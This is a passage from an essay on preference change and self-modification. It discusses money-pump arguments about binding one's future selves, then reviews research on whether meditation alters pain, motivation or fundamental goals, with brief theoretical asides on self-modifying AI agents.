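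This willingness to pay makes even a sophisticated chooser exploitable. In the decision tree, A is worth 10 to you and C is worth 6, so you would pay any price below 4 to bind yourself to A. Suppose someone charges you 3. Like the job candidate, you knew the whole set-up in advance and still paid for something you could have had for free, by waiting and then choosing A. But paying wasn't a mistake, because given how you would have chosen later, A at a price of 3 was the best result you could get.

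McClennen's idea of cooperation is more attractive here. If you will end up with A anyway, both your selves would rather not pay for it. Your later self would therefore gain if your present self could trust her to choose A without being forced to.

Parfit's young Russian nobleman fears losing his socialist ideals and can't rely on his older self to give the land away, so he binds himself with a signed document and a promise from his wife. Unlike the ropes that held Ulysses, though, his wife can listen to arguments. When the older man asks her to release him, she has to decide whether she owes her loyalty to him or to the younger man.

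The threat of exploitation doesn't help her choose between the two men, because the family could avoid wasting money by consistently following either man's wishes. The younger man has the advantage only because he acts first, which doesn't show that his ideals are better or that he has a stronger claim to the land. Strotz's oldest brother has the same advantage, since he could put the estate into an irrevocable trust before his brothers have any say.

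Yoaav Isaacs would side with the younger nobleman because he thinks decisions depend only on present preferences. As Strohmaier and Messerli explain, he thinks you should stop a later self from getting what she wants if it is the opposite of what you want now. They doubt that this settles such conflicts. In their example, Luke values his working life and resents that he will one day prefer to retire and go fishing. He might save less money to make sure that his older self can't. Luke and the nobleman are in the same position, but many people will sympathise with the younger nobleman and the older Luke. If so, they are probably judging what each self wants rather than which self came first.

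Strotz thought that people would bind themselves more often if they were sure about the future. Because they don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, they also give things up to keep their options open. The nobleman, for example, might discover that the peasants would be better off with a different arrangement, and then regret having made his gift so hard to change.

### Ahmed's objection to discounting future selves

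Some preference reversals come from the way people discount the future. Parfit thinks it reasonable to care less about your future selves as your connections to them weaken. Those connections fade quickly at first and then slowly, so if you discount this way, the same delay matters more to you when it is about to happen than when it is far away.

Ahmed objects that this unevenness makes you exploitable. In an invented example, you can arrange in January to receive chocolate on a weekend in December. In January, a block on the Sunday is worth 0.9 times as much to you as a block on the Saturday. By the Friday before that weekend, the Sunday block is worth only half as much to you as the Saturday block.

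| Plan | Saturday | Sunday | Value in January | Value on the Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10 blocks | 10 blocks | 19 | 15 |
| Mostly Sunday | 5 blocks | 16 blocks | 19.4 | 13 |
| Smaller equal shares | 9 blocks | 9 blocks | 17.1 | 13.5 |

In January, you choose "mostly Sunday" over "equal shares". On the Friday, someone offers to exchange it for "smaller equal shares", and you accept. You get nine blocks on each day when you could have had ten.

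Ahmed argues that how much you discount a given delay should not depend on today's date. Strotz showed that, if this condition holds, you can avoid losses of this kind only by discounting at a constant rate. Since connections between selves don't fade at a constant rate, Ahmed concludes that discounting in Parfit's way is irrational.

Pettigrew first questions the claim about dates. Suppose Alice has an ordinary day on 1 March but her first child is born on 1 September. She will remember much more of 1 September, so her selves on 1 and 2 September will be more closely connected than her selves on 1 and 2 March. She may therefore reasonably discount a day's delay by different amounts on the two dates. But Pettigrew concedes that someone whose days are all alike would discount as Ahmed requires and would still be exploitable. He therefore has to deny that being exploitable makes a person irrational.

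He points out that the trick with the theatre tickets works on anyone whose preferences reverse, whatever the reason. If being exploitable were enough to make you irrational, it would be irrational to change your mind about which musical to see. This standard would also count against Pettigrew's own theory, because a person who always gives extra weight to her present self will change her decision utilities as time passes.

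He argues mainly by comparison with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose you are 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet. You would pay £9 for a bet that returns £10 if Andi is under five feet. You would also accept £4 in return for agreeing to pay £10 if Andi is under six feet. Together, these bets lose you at least £5 whatever Andi's height.

Pettigrew doesn't think this loss alone proves you irrational, since you may never meet anyone who offers both bets. The better argument is that some other set of beliefs would serve you better on average over all the bets you might face, however tall Andi is. Mathematicians have proved that a better set always exists when beliefs break the laws of probability. The proof relies on a fixed utility function to measure how well each bet turns out.

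An agent whose preferences change has no fixed function of this kind. If you had preferred *In the Heights* all day, you would have saved £10. But with those preferences, if your friend had offered you a free choice in the morning with no chance to swap, you would have picked *In the Heights*, which is the worse ticket by the preferences you actually had that morning. Pettigrew concludes that no alternative set of preferences is better by the standards of both selves, so the possible loss doesn't show that you should have had different preferences.

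This seems right as a defence of changing one's mind, but he is less convincing when he says that people have no reason to expect the choices that would exploit them. Many changes of preference are predictable, and sellers can plan around them. Strotz described car dealers who asked for no down payment and no other payments for two months, and an army that gave volunteers leave starting the day they enlisted. Someone who knows her preferences will change in a regular way should expect such offers and prepare for them. If she fails to prepare, we can criticise her planning without criticising the change.

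### When an agent can choose how it will change

An agent that can edit its preferences could avoid all these losses by settling on one set and keeping it. If edits take little effort, the agent has some reason to do this, but that reason doesn't determine which set to keep. In the morning, you could make your preference for *Hamilton* permanent, or you could start preferring *In the Heights* at once. Either way, you would never pay to swap. If you followed the present-goal rule, you would keep your preference for *Hamilton*. Someone who followed the later-satisfaction rule might choose the other edit, and you couldn't use a money pump to show that she was wrong.

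You could also protect yourself by ceasing to want anything. If you were indifferent between all outcomes, you would never have a reason to pay for a trade. Others could take everything you own, but you would not count it as a loss. Avoiding exploitation is therefore too weak an aim to guide an agent that can choose what to want.

An agent can sometimes change its preferences without becoming exploitable. Someone who likes sorbet on Mondays and chocolate on Fridays can order both desserts on Monday and won't want to change the order later. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* argues that consumers whose tastes change can be less vulnerable to exploitation if they have no need to revise their plans. Deliberate changes can be safe too. MacIntosh's leader predicts how a new preference for retaliation will affect her actions, and she adopts it only because the whole plan is best by her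 old preferences.

The danger is greater when an agent considers one change at a time. The paperclip maximiser that came to hate paperclips approved each change according to its goals at the time, but it didn't foresee the second offer when it accepted the first. Someone could exploit such an agent by offering it a series of edits that are each attractive when offered. To protect itself, the agent would have to predict the result of the whole series before accepting the first edit, which real agents can do only imperfectly.

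The coherence argument has a modest practical consequence for the novelist. She shouldn't pay her publisher £500 for a later deadline and then go on a retreat that will make her stop caring about the deadline. She can avoid this waste by either staying at work or going on the retreat without paying.

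## What meditators can and cannot change

The example of the novelist assumes that a long retreat would stop her caring about her book. Meditators are the standard example of people who deliberately edit their own minds, and many of them say that meditation changed what they want. They could mean that they have more pleasant feelings while meditating, find pain less unpleasant, or feel less driven to do things. They could also mean that they lost a fundamental preference, as the novelist would, which is the change researchers know least about.

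### Bliss in a brain scanner

Buddhist texts describe eight states of deep absorption, called jhanas, which a meditator enters one after another by concentrating on a single object, such as the breath. The early states are joyful or blissful. Later ones are calmer, and in the last four awareness seems boundless while sights, sounds and thoughts about oneself fade. Practitioners quoted in *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release* say that attention to the breath produces joy and calm, which in turn make it easier to keep attending.

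Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025), in *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, scanned the brains of 20 people experienced in the jhanas, who had meditated for an average of 17 years and about 20,500 hours. They pressed a button each time they moved to the next state, and afterwards rated qualities such as bliss and steadiness of attention from 1 to 10. For comparison, they also counted down from 10,000 in fives or recalled the events of the past week. During the jhanas, activity fell in areas at the front of the brain associated with narrative thought and control, and rose in areas further back that process the senses.

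This is good evidence that the meditators were doing something unusual, but weaker evidence that they felt bliss. The team found that the brain activity resembled maps of attention from earlier studies and did not resemble maps of fear, stress or anxiety. Similar maps don't guarantee similar experiences, so the evidence for bliss is still mainly the meditators' own ratings. The team also recruited people who already had the skill, so the study can't show how many others could learn it.

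Estimates of how long it takes to reach jhana vary widely. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, some people describe reaching it after a few months of practice. Jhourney, a company that runs meditation retreats, advertises that it can guide complete beginners there in less than a week. The word "jhana" may not refer to the same state in each case.

Studies of other kinds of meditation have found smaller changes in feeling. Ehmann, Sezer and colleagues (2025), in *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*, reviewed research on people with at least 1,500 hours of practice. In one study, 12 experienced Zen meditators and 10 beginners looked at emotional pictures. Both groups rated the pictures, including the pleasant ones, as less intense while meditating, with no difference between the groups. The effect therefore seems to have come from meditating at the time rather than from years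 of practice.

In another study, 15 Tibetan Buddhists with about 40,000 hours of meditation each looked at upsetting material. Compassion meditation gave them more positive feelings than trying to reinterpret what they saw, but reinterpreting it reduced their negative feelings more. Even very experienced meditators apparently can't adjust all their feelings with one technique.

### Pain that bothers people less

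Researchers often ask people to rate a pain's intensity and unpleasantness separately. The two can differ, just as a concert and a drill can be equally loud but not equally annoying. If meditation reduces only the unpleasantness, the meditator still feels the pain as intensely but minds it less.

Several small studies have found roughly this. When both groups watched their sensations without reacting, nine Tibetan Buddhists with at least 10,000 hours of practice found painful heat less unpleasant than ten novices did, but no less intense. When both groups concentrated on something other than the pain, the difference disappeared. In a later study that Ehmann and colleagues describe, 14 meditators with an average of 27,000 hours of practice also found heat less unpleasant than 14 novices did. Parts of the meditators' brains that register important events responded more strongly to the heat,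 which suggests that they weren't simply ignoring it.

People may not need thousands of hours to get some of this benefit. *Mindfulness meditation is related to sensory-affective uncoupling of pain* (2020) compared experts, who had practised for about 41,000 hours on average, with beginners, who had practised for about 19. Both groups found pain less unpleasant when they observed it and let it pass.

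The separation between intensity and unpleasantness isn't always clear. In some studies, Zen meditators were also less sensitive to the heat itself. *The Effects of Mindfulness‐Based Programs on Pain‐Related Cognitions*, a 2026 meta-analysis, combined 15 trials with 1,090 people who had chronic muscle or joint pain. Compared with no treatment, mindfulness programmes reduced the intensity of their pain by 0.80 standard deviations, which is a large effect. But the trials' results varied widely, the reduction fell to 0.49 without two outlying trials, and the evidence was rated as low in certainty. A single short session may do little. In *Waiting for pain*, also from 2026, a ten-minute recording made people more mindful but did not make a painful procedure hurt less.

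Scientists also disagree about how meditation changes pain. *Differential Effects of Meditation States on Neural Pain Processing* describes two models. In the first, the sensation arrives as usual, but the negative judgement that normally follows is weaker or absent. In the second, the meditator uses mental effort to reduce the pain signal before the negative judgement would occur.

All these findings rest on what people say about their pain, and experienced meditators know what their practice is supposed to do to it. People who tolerate discomfort well may also be more likely to keep meditating for decades. The randomised trials on chronic pain avoid this second problem, but people who get no treatment know they are getting none.

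Even if the findings are right, they don't show that anyone's fundamental preferences changed. A woman who stops fearing the dentist because she minds the drilling less still wants to avoid unpleasantness, just as someone who switches from sorbet to chocolate still wants a pleasant taste.

### Less motivated to do what?

The meditation teacher Kenneth Folk has said that in his most mindful moments he is "just sitting here dumb and happy" and not motivated. Hafenbrack and Vohs (2018) quote him in *Mindfulness Meditation Impairs Task Motivation but Not Performance*, which tests whether the same is true of other people. In the first experiment, 109 American adults listened to a 15-minute recording that either guided them to attend to their breath or told them to think about whatever came to mind. They then learned that they would have to solve ten difficult anagrams, and reported how motivated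 they were and how many minutes they would spend. The meditators scored 0.46 standard deviations lower. An eight-minute recording had a similar effect on 90 people who were about to retype part of a software company's privacy policy, even though the best typists had a chance of a cash bonus.

Hafenbrack and Vohs combined six of their experiments, including unpublished ones, with 745 participants in total. On average, meditators were 0.28 standard deviations less motivated than the comparison group. With that difference, about 39% of meditators would be more motivated than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 50% if meditation had no effect.

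However, Hafenbrack and Vohs found no clear difference in performance between meditators and others across 14 experiments with 1,588 people. In the retyping experiment, the meditators copied 59 words on average and the others copied 56. They suggest that meditating lowered people's motivation by making them think less about the future and feel less energetic, but also helped them concentrate by giving them a break from their worries.

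None of this bears directly on what people want for its own sake, since hardly anyone values solving anagrams in itself. In *No Effects of a Brief Mindfulness Intervention on Controlled Motivation and Amotivation*, Oberleiter, Wainig and colleagues (2022) make this criticism and add that Hafenbrack and Vohs did not measure motivation before people meditated. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether meditation lowered motivation or mind-wandering raised it.

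Experiments on people's own goals have had different results. *Mindfully motivated* (2021), by the psychologists Aidan Smyth and Marina Milyavskaya, compared a short meditation with a podcast in a study of 200 people. Meditation left people's motivation to pursue their personal goals about the same, but the podcast lowered it, so the meditators were more motivated afterwards. The two groups were equally motivated to do anagrams, unlike in the first anagram experiment. This study is the closest available check on that experiment, but it isn't an exact replication because the comparison group heard a podcast.

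Oberleiter and colleagues asked people to name a goal for the next week and measured their motivation before and after a ten-minute guided meditation or a video about emojis. Meditation strengthened the more autonomous kinds of motivation, in which people act from interest or because they value the goal, by 0.48 standard deviations. It had no important effect on motivation from outside rewards or punishments. The main weakness is that 56 of the 147 people assigned to a group dropped out or stopped their recording early, leaving 91. People who found the meditation tedious may have been more likely to leave.

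Donald, Bradshaw and Ryan (2020) combined 89 studies of more than 25,000 people and found that more mindful people tend to act more from interest and personal values, and less from pressure. But this correlation doesn't show whether mindfulness changes motivation or the reverse, and experiments are scarce. *A meta-analysis of the association between mindfulness and motivation* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2023) included 27 correlational studies and only seven that tested an intervention.

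These results may mean that a little meditation makes people less willing to do chores for strangers without reducing their commitment to their own projects. If so, an hour of meditation would probably affect the novelist's motivation to do her tax return more than her motivation to write her book. But most of the experiments tested a single session, largely on people with little experience, and measured motivation within minutes, so they provide little evidence about the effects of months of silent meditation.

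### Do the goals themselves change?

The closest thing to a test is a four-week study by Kappes and colleagues (2023). They randomly assigned 228 people to short daily mindfulness exercises or a waiting list, and asked them about goals they had already set themselves. Those who did the exercises reported more progress towards their goals. They also came to rate all their goals as slightly less important, regardless of why they held them or how attainable they had seemed. People on the waiting list mainly downgraded goals that looked hard to attain and that they had adopted for less personal reasons.

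These two findings can fit together. Suppose the novelist's rating of a finished book fell from 10 to 9, but working more calmly raised her chance of finishing from 0.6 to 0.7. By her original ratings, her expected utility would rise from 6 to 7. An agent who follows the present-goal rule could therefore welcome a small loss of attachment.

There is reason for caution, though, because the team had not predicted the fall in importance and people reported their own progress. A rating of importance may also combine how much a person values a goal with how anxious she is about it. Someone who used to worry about her Italian might rate it lower once she is calmer, even though she wants to speak it as much as ever.

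Behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. Ehmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which 26 Buddhist meditators and 40 other people played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. The meditators were more willing to accept lopsided offers. They might have cared less about fairness, or cared just as much but felt less angry. Brain scans slightly favour the second explanation, because unfair offers caused less activity in a part of the meditators' brains involved in emotion.

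The studies of long-term meditators in the review's main table cover perception, emotion, altered states and decision-making. None measured whether people's main aims in life had changed. Nearly all compared experienced meditators with other people at a single point in time, so even if they had found a difference in aims, it wouldn't show that meditation caused it. Someone who can spend 20,000 hours meditating may have cared less about a career to begin with. Such studies also tend to miss people who tried meditation and quit. Ehmann and colleagues note that intensive retreats can cause distress and, in severe cases, mania or psychosis, and those who suffer most are unlikely to be practising ten years later.

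To find out whether a retreat changes fundamental preferences, researchers would need to ask people before they go what they value, follow them for years afterwards, and compare them with applicants who had to wait for a place.

### Retraining the system that produces frustration

In *Retraining neural networks by meditation*, the computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen treats suffering as largely a signal of frustration. The brain predicts how much reward it will get and compares the prediction with the result, and any shortfall is a "reward loss". A loss hurts more if the brain was more certain of its prediction, pays more attention to the loss, or replays it in memory or imagination. Hyvärinen thinks meditation can reduce all three.

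An invented example shows how much the changes differ. The novelist expects a review worth 10 to her and gets one worth 4. Suppose her suffering equals the loss multiplied by the number of times she experiences it, and she replays the review in her mind nine times.

| Change | Loss each time | Times experienced | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| She doesn't replay the review | 6 | 1 | 6 |
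| She had expected a review worth 5 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| She doesn't care about reviews | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Only the last change alters her goal. In the second and third rows she would still choose a good review over a bad one. Someone who wants to suffer less therefore has ways to do it without giving up what she cares about.

A meditator can't make any of these changes just by deciding to. According to Hyvärinen, unconscious networks in the brain make the predictions, and they learn slowly, from many examples. Telling herself that nothing lasts has little effect on them, because they don't work with words. But she has some control over her attention. By watching each breath end and each pleasure fade, she gives the networks examples of impermanence. Hyvärinen compares this to a professor who tells students to read a book instead of giving a lecture.

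This is a much clumsier kind of self-modification than in the formal model, where an agent picks its next utility function in a single step. A meditator picks her training data and has to wait to see what she learns from it. An AI could change its own connections directly, but Hyvärinen suggests that it might also do better to train on selected data, because a direct edit could damage something else it has learned.

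Changing a prediction can also change what a person does. Suppose meditation convinces the novelist that the world is less controllable than she thought, and she multiplies her chance of finishing the book by the same factor *c* whether she stays or goes. Staying at work then scores 6*c* and the retreat scores *c* + 2. Once *c* falls below 0.4, she should go, although her utility function hasn't changed. This corrects a mistake if her original estimates were too hopeful, but if they were accurate, she is now too pessimistic and may not finish a book she still wants to finish.

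Hyvärinen acknowledges that the mechanisms of meditation "are far from being understood", and his account is mainly an interpretation of existing findings. It fits the studies of pain and performance fairly well, in which people seem to react less without losing the ability to notice or do things. But those studies don't show that people react less because their predictions of reward changed.

### Why people who can feel bliss still go to work

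Nick Cammarata of OpenAI sometimes enters jhana, a blissful meditative state. According to Astral Codex Ten, he describes it as far more pleasurable than even very good sex, and available on demand with no side effects. Yet he keeps a normal job and social life, and often "forgets" that bliss is an option.

A meditator who can enter jhana but keeps his job is an awkward case for the view that people simply pursue later satisfaction. He is also awkward for the Lebowski theorem, which predicts that a clever enough mind will hack its own rewards. Suppose an hour of jhana has a satisfaction score of 10, and his other waking hours score 6 if he keeps his job and 2 if he loses it. If he is awake for 16 hours and his job leaves time for four hours of jhana, his day scores 40 + 72 = 112. If he gives up the job and spends 12 hours in jhana, it scores 120 + 8 = 128. By the later-satisfaction rule,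 he should resign. His staying suggests that he doesn't follow the rule, but it doesn't prove the rule wrong, because he might be choosing badly.

The blog's explanation is that people can enjoy something (liking) without feeling drawn to get it again (wanting), and vice versa. An addict may feel compelled to take a drug he no longer enjoys. Jhana would be the reverse, an intense pleasure that people hardly seek out. The post illustrates how strange this is by having readers imagine a town with free delicious food, wonderful company and every other pleasure, and say how far away it would have to be before they visited less than once a week. Most people would probably travel further than the few steps to a meditation cushion.

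If this explanation is right, Cammarata's case is less reassuring about machines than it seems, because a meditator neglecting his bliss doesn't show that a reward-seeking machine would neglect its reward. Training by reinforcement makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever raises its reward, so a pleasure that people don't tend to repeat isn't a reward in this sense, however good it feels.

A simpler explanation is that Cammarata values other things besides pleasure. He says he has become less interested in casual sex because jhana is an easier way to get pleasure, which is what the present-goal rule predicts if he wanted casual sex for the pleasure. But he may want his job for reasons that bliss doesn't satisfy, which would explain why he still goes to work. Having other values doesn't explain why he forgets about jhana in his free time, since anyone who values pleasure at all has a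 reason to take some when they can do so without giving up anything else.

Trying to reach bliss may also prevent meditators from reaching it. In Clearer Thinking's *How To Pursue Goals without Striving* (2026), Jhourney's chief executive, Stephen Zerfas, says that meditators who strive for a result become tense, and that letting go of this tension gives them access to deeper states. Their position resembles Nadia's when wanting to teach makes her less likely to enjoy teaching. The people who crave jhana most may never reach it, and anyone who does may have had to stop craving it first.

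Finally, the people we hear from are a biased sample. Someone who writes about jhana while working at an AI company has kept his job, but others have left theirs for monasteries. The meditators whom Yang and colleagues scanned had practised for over three hours a day on average, so they can't have forgotten about meditation often.

The simpler explanations probably explain a good deal. The idea that jhana is intensely liked but barely wanted is more interesting, but it rests on a few people's self-reports. Researchers could test it by recording how often people who can enter jhana do so on days when they have nothing else to do.

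### Whether desire goes or only compulsion

Zerfas believes meditators can keep their goals and lose only the strain of pursuing them. He used to be on edge for days after his company's quarterly planning, because when he wrote down a goal, he was in effect agreeing to be unhappy until he reached it. He learned to reassure himself that he would be all right even if he failed, and he says he now sleeps better and takes more risks. He calls self-criticism and fear "dirty fuel" and thinks people can achieve as much or more without them. He has a commercial interest in this view, since many of his customers are high achievers who would presumably not pay to lose their ambition.

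Older Buddhist teaching can sound much more radical. In a passage that Hyvärinen quotes, the Buddha tells his followers to "abandon desire for whatever is impermanent", which, taken literally, includes companies and novels.

Hyvärinen's account suggests how both kinds of report could be accurate. He describes a chain that begins when something strikes a person as pleasant or unpleasant. A desire follows, then an intention, a plan and an action. If the result falls short, the brain registers an error, and the person suffers. With practice, meditators learn to notice the separate links and can interrupt the chain at different places. Theravada Buddhism emphasises stopping it at the desire or the intention. The person then forms no plan and does nothing, much as Folk describes. Someone who interrupts it later still plans and acts, but doesn't turn a failure into a judgement on herself, which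 is closer to what Zerfas describes.

Hyvärinen mainly discusses sudden, "hot" desires here, such as the urge for chocolate at the sight of it. A person could learn to stop these and still have long-term aims. He points out that people walk without any burning desire to put one foot in front of the other. Similarly, Zerfas once lost a list of ambitious fitness goals under his bed. When he found it six months later, he had exceeded them all because he had kept going to the gym out of habit. However, he had built the habit to serve his fitness goals. Someone who started with no goals would have no reason to build one habit over another.

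In *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, the cognitive scientist Ruben Laukkonen expects advanced meditators to differ from other people mainly in being less reactive, holding their beliefs less tightly and changing their minds more readily. He thinks these lasting differences are very hard to detect, because even someone with a profound insight still needs a working picture of the world. If he is right, brain scans may not settle the argument between practitioners.

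Some of that argument may be about words. A meditator who says she has no desires left may mean that she has no cravings, and she may still choose tea over coffee. Her choices are better evidence than her description, especially when she has to give something up. If the novelist comes home saying she no longer minds about her book, and her laptop then breaks with the only copy of the manuscript on it, she will calmly pay someone to recover the file if she has lost only the compulsion, but she won't if she really rates every outcome at 9.
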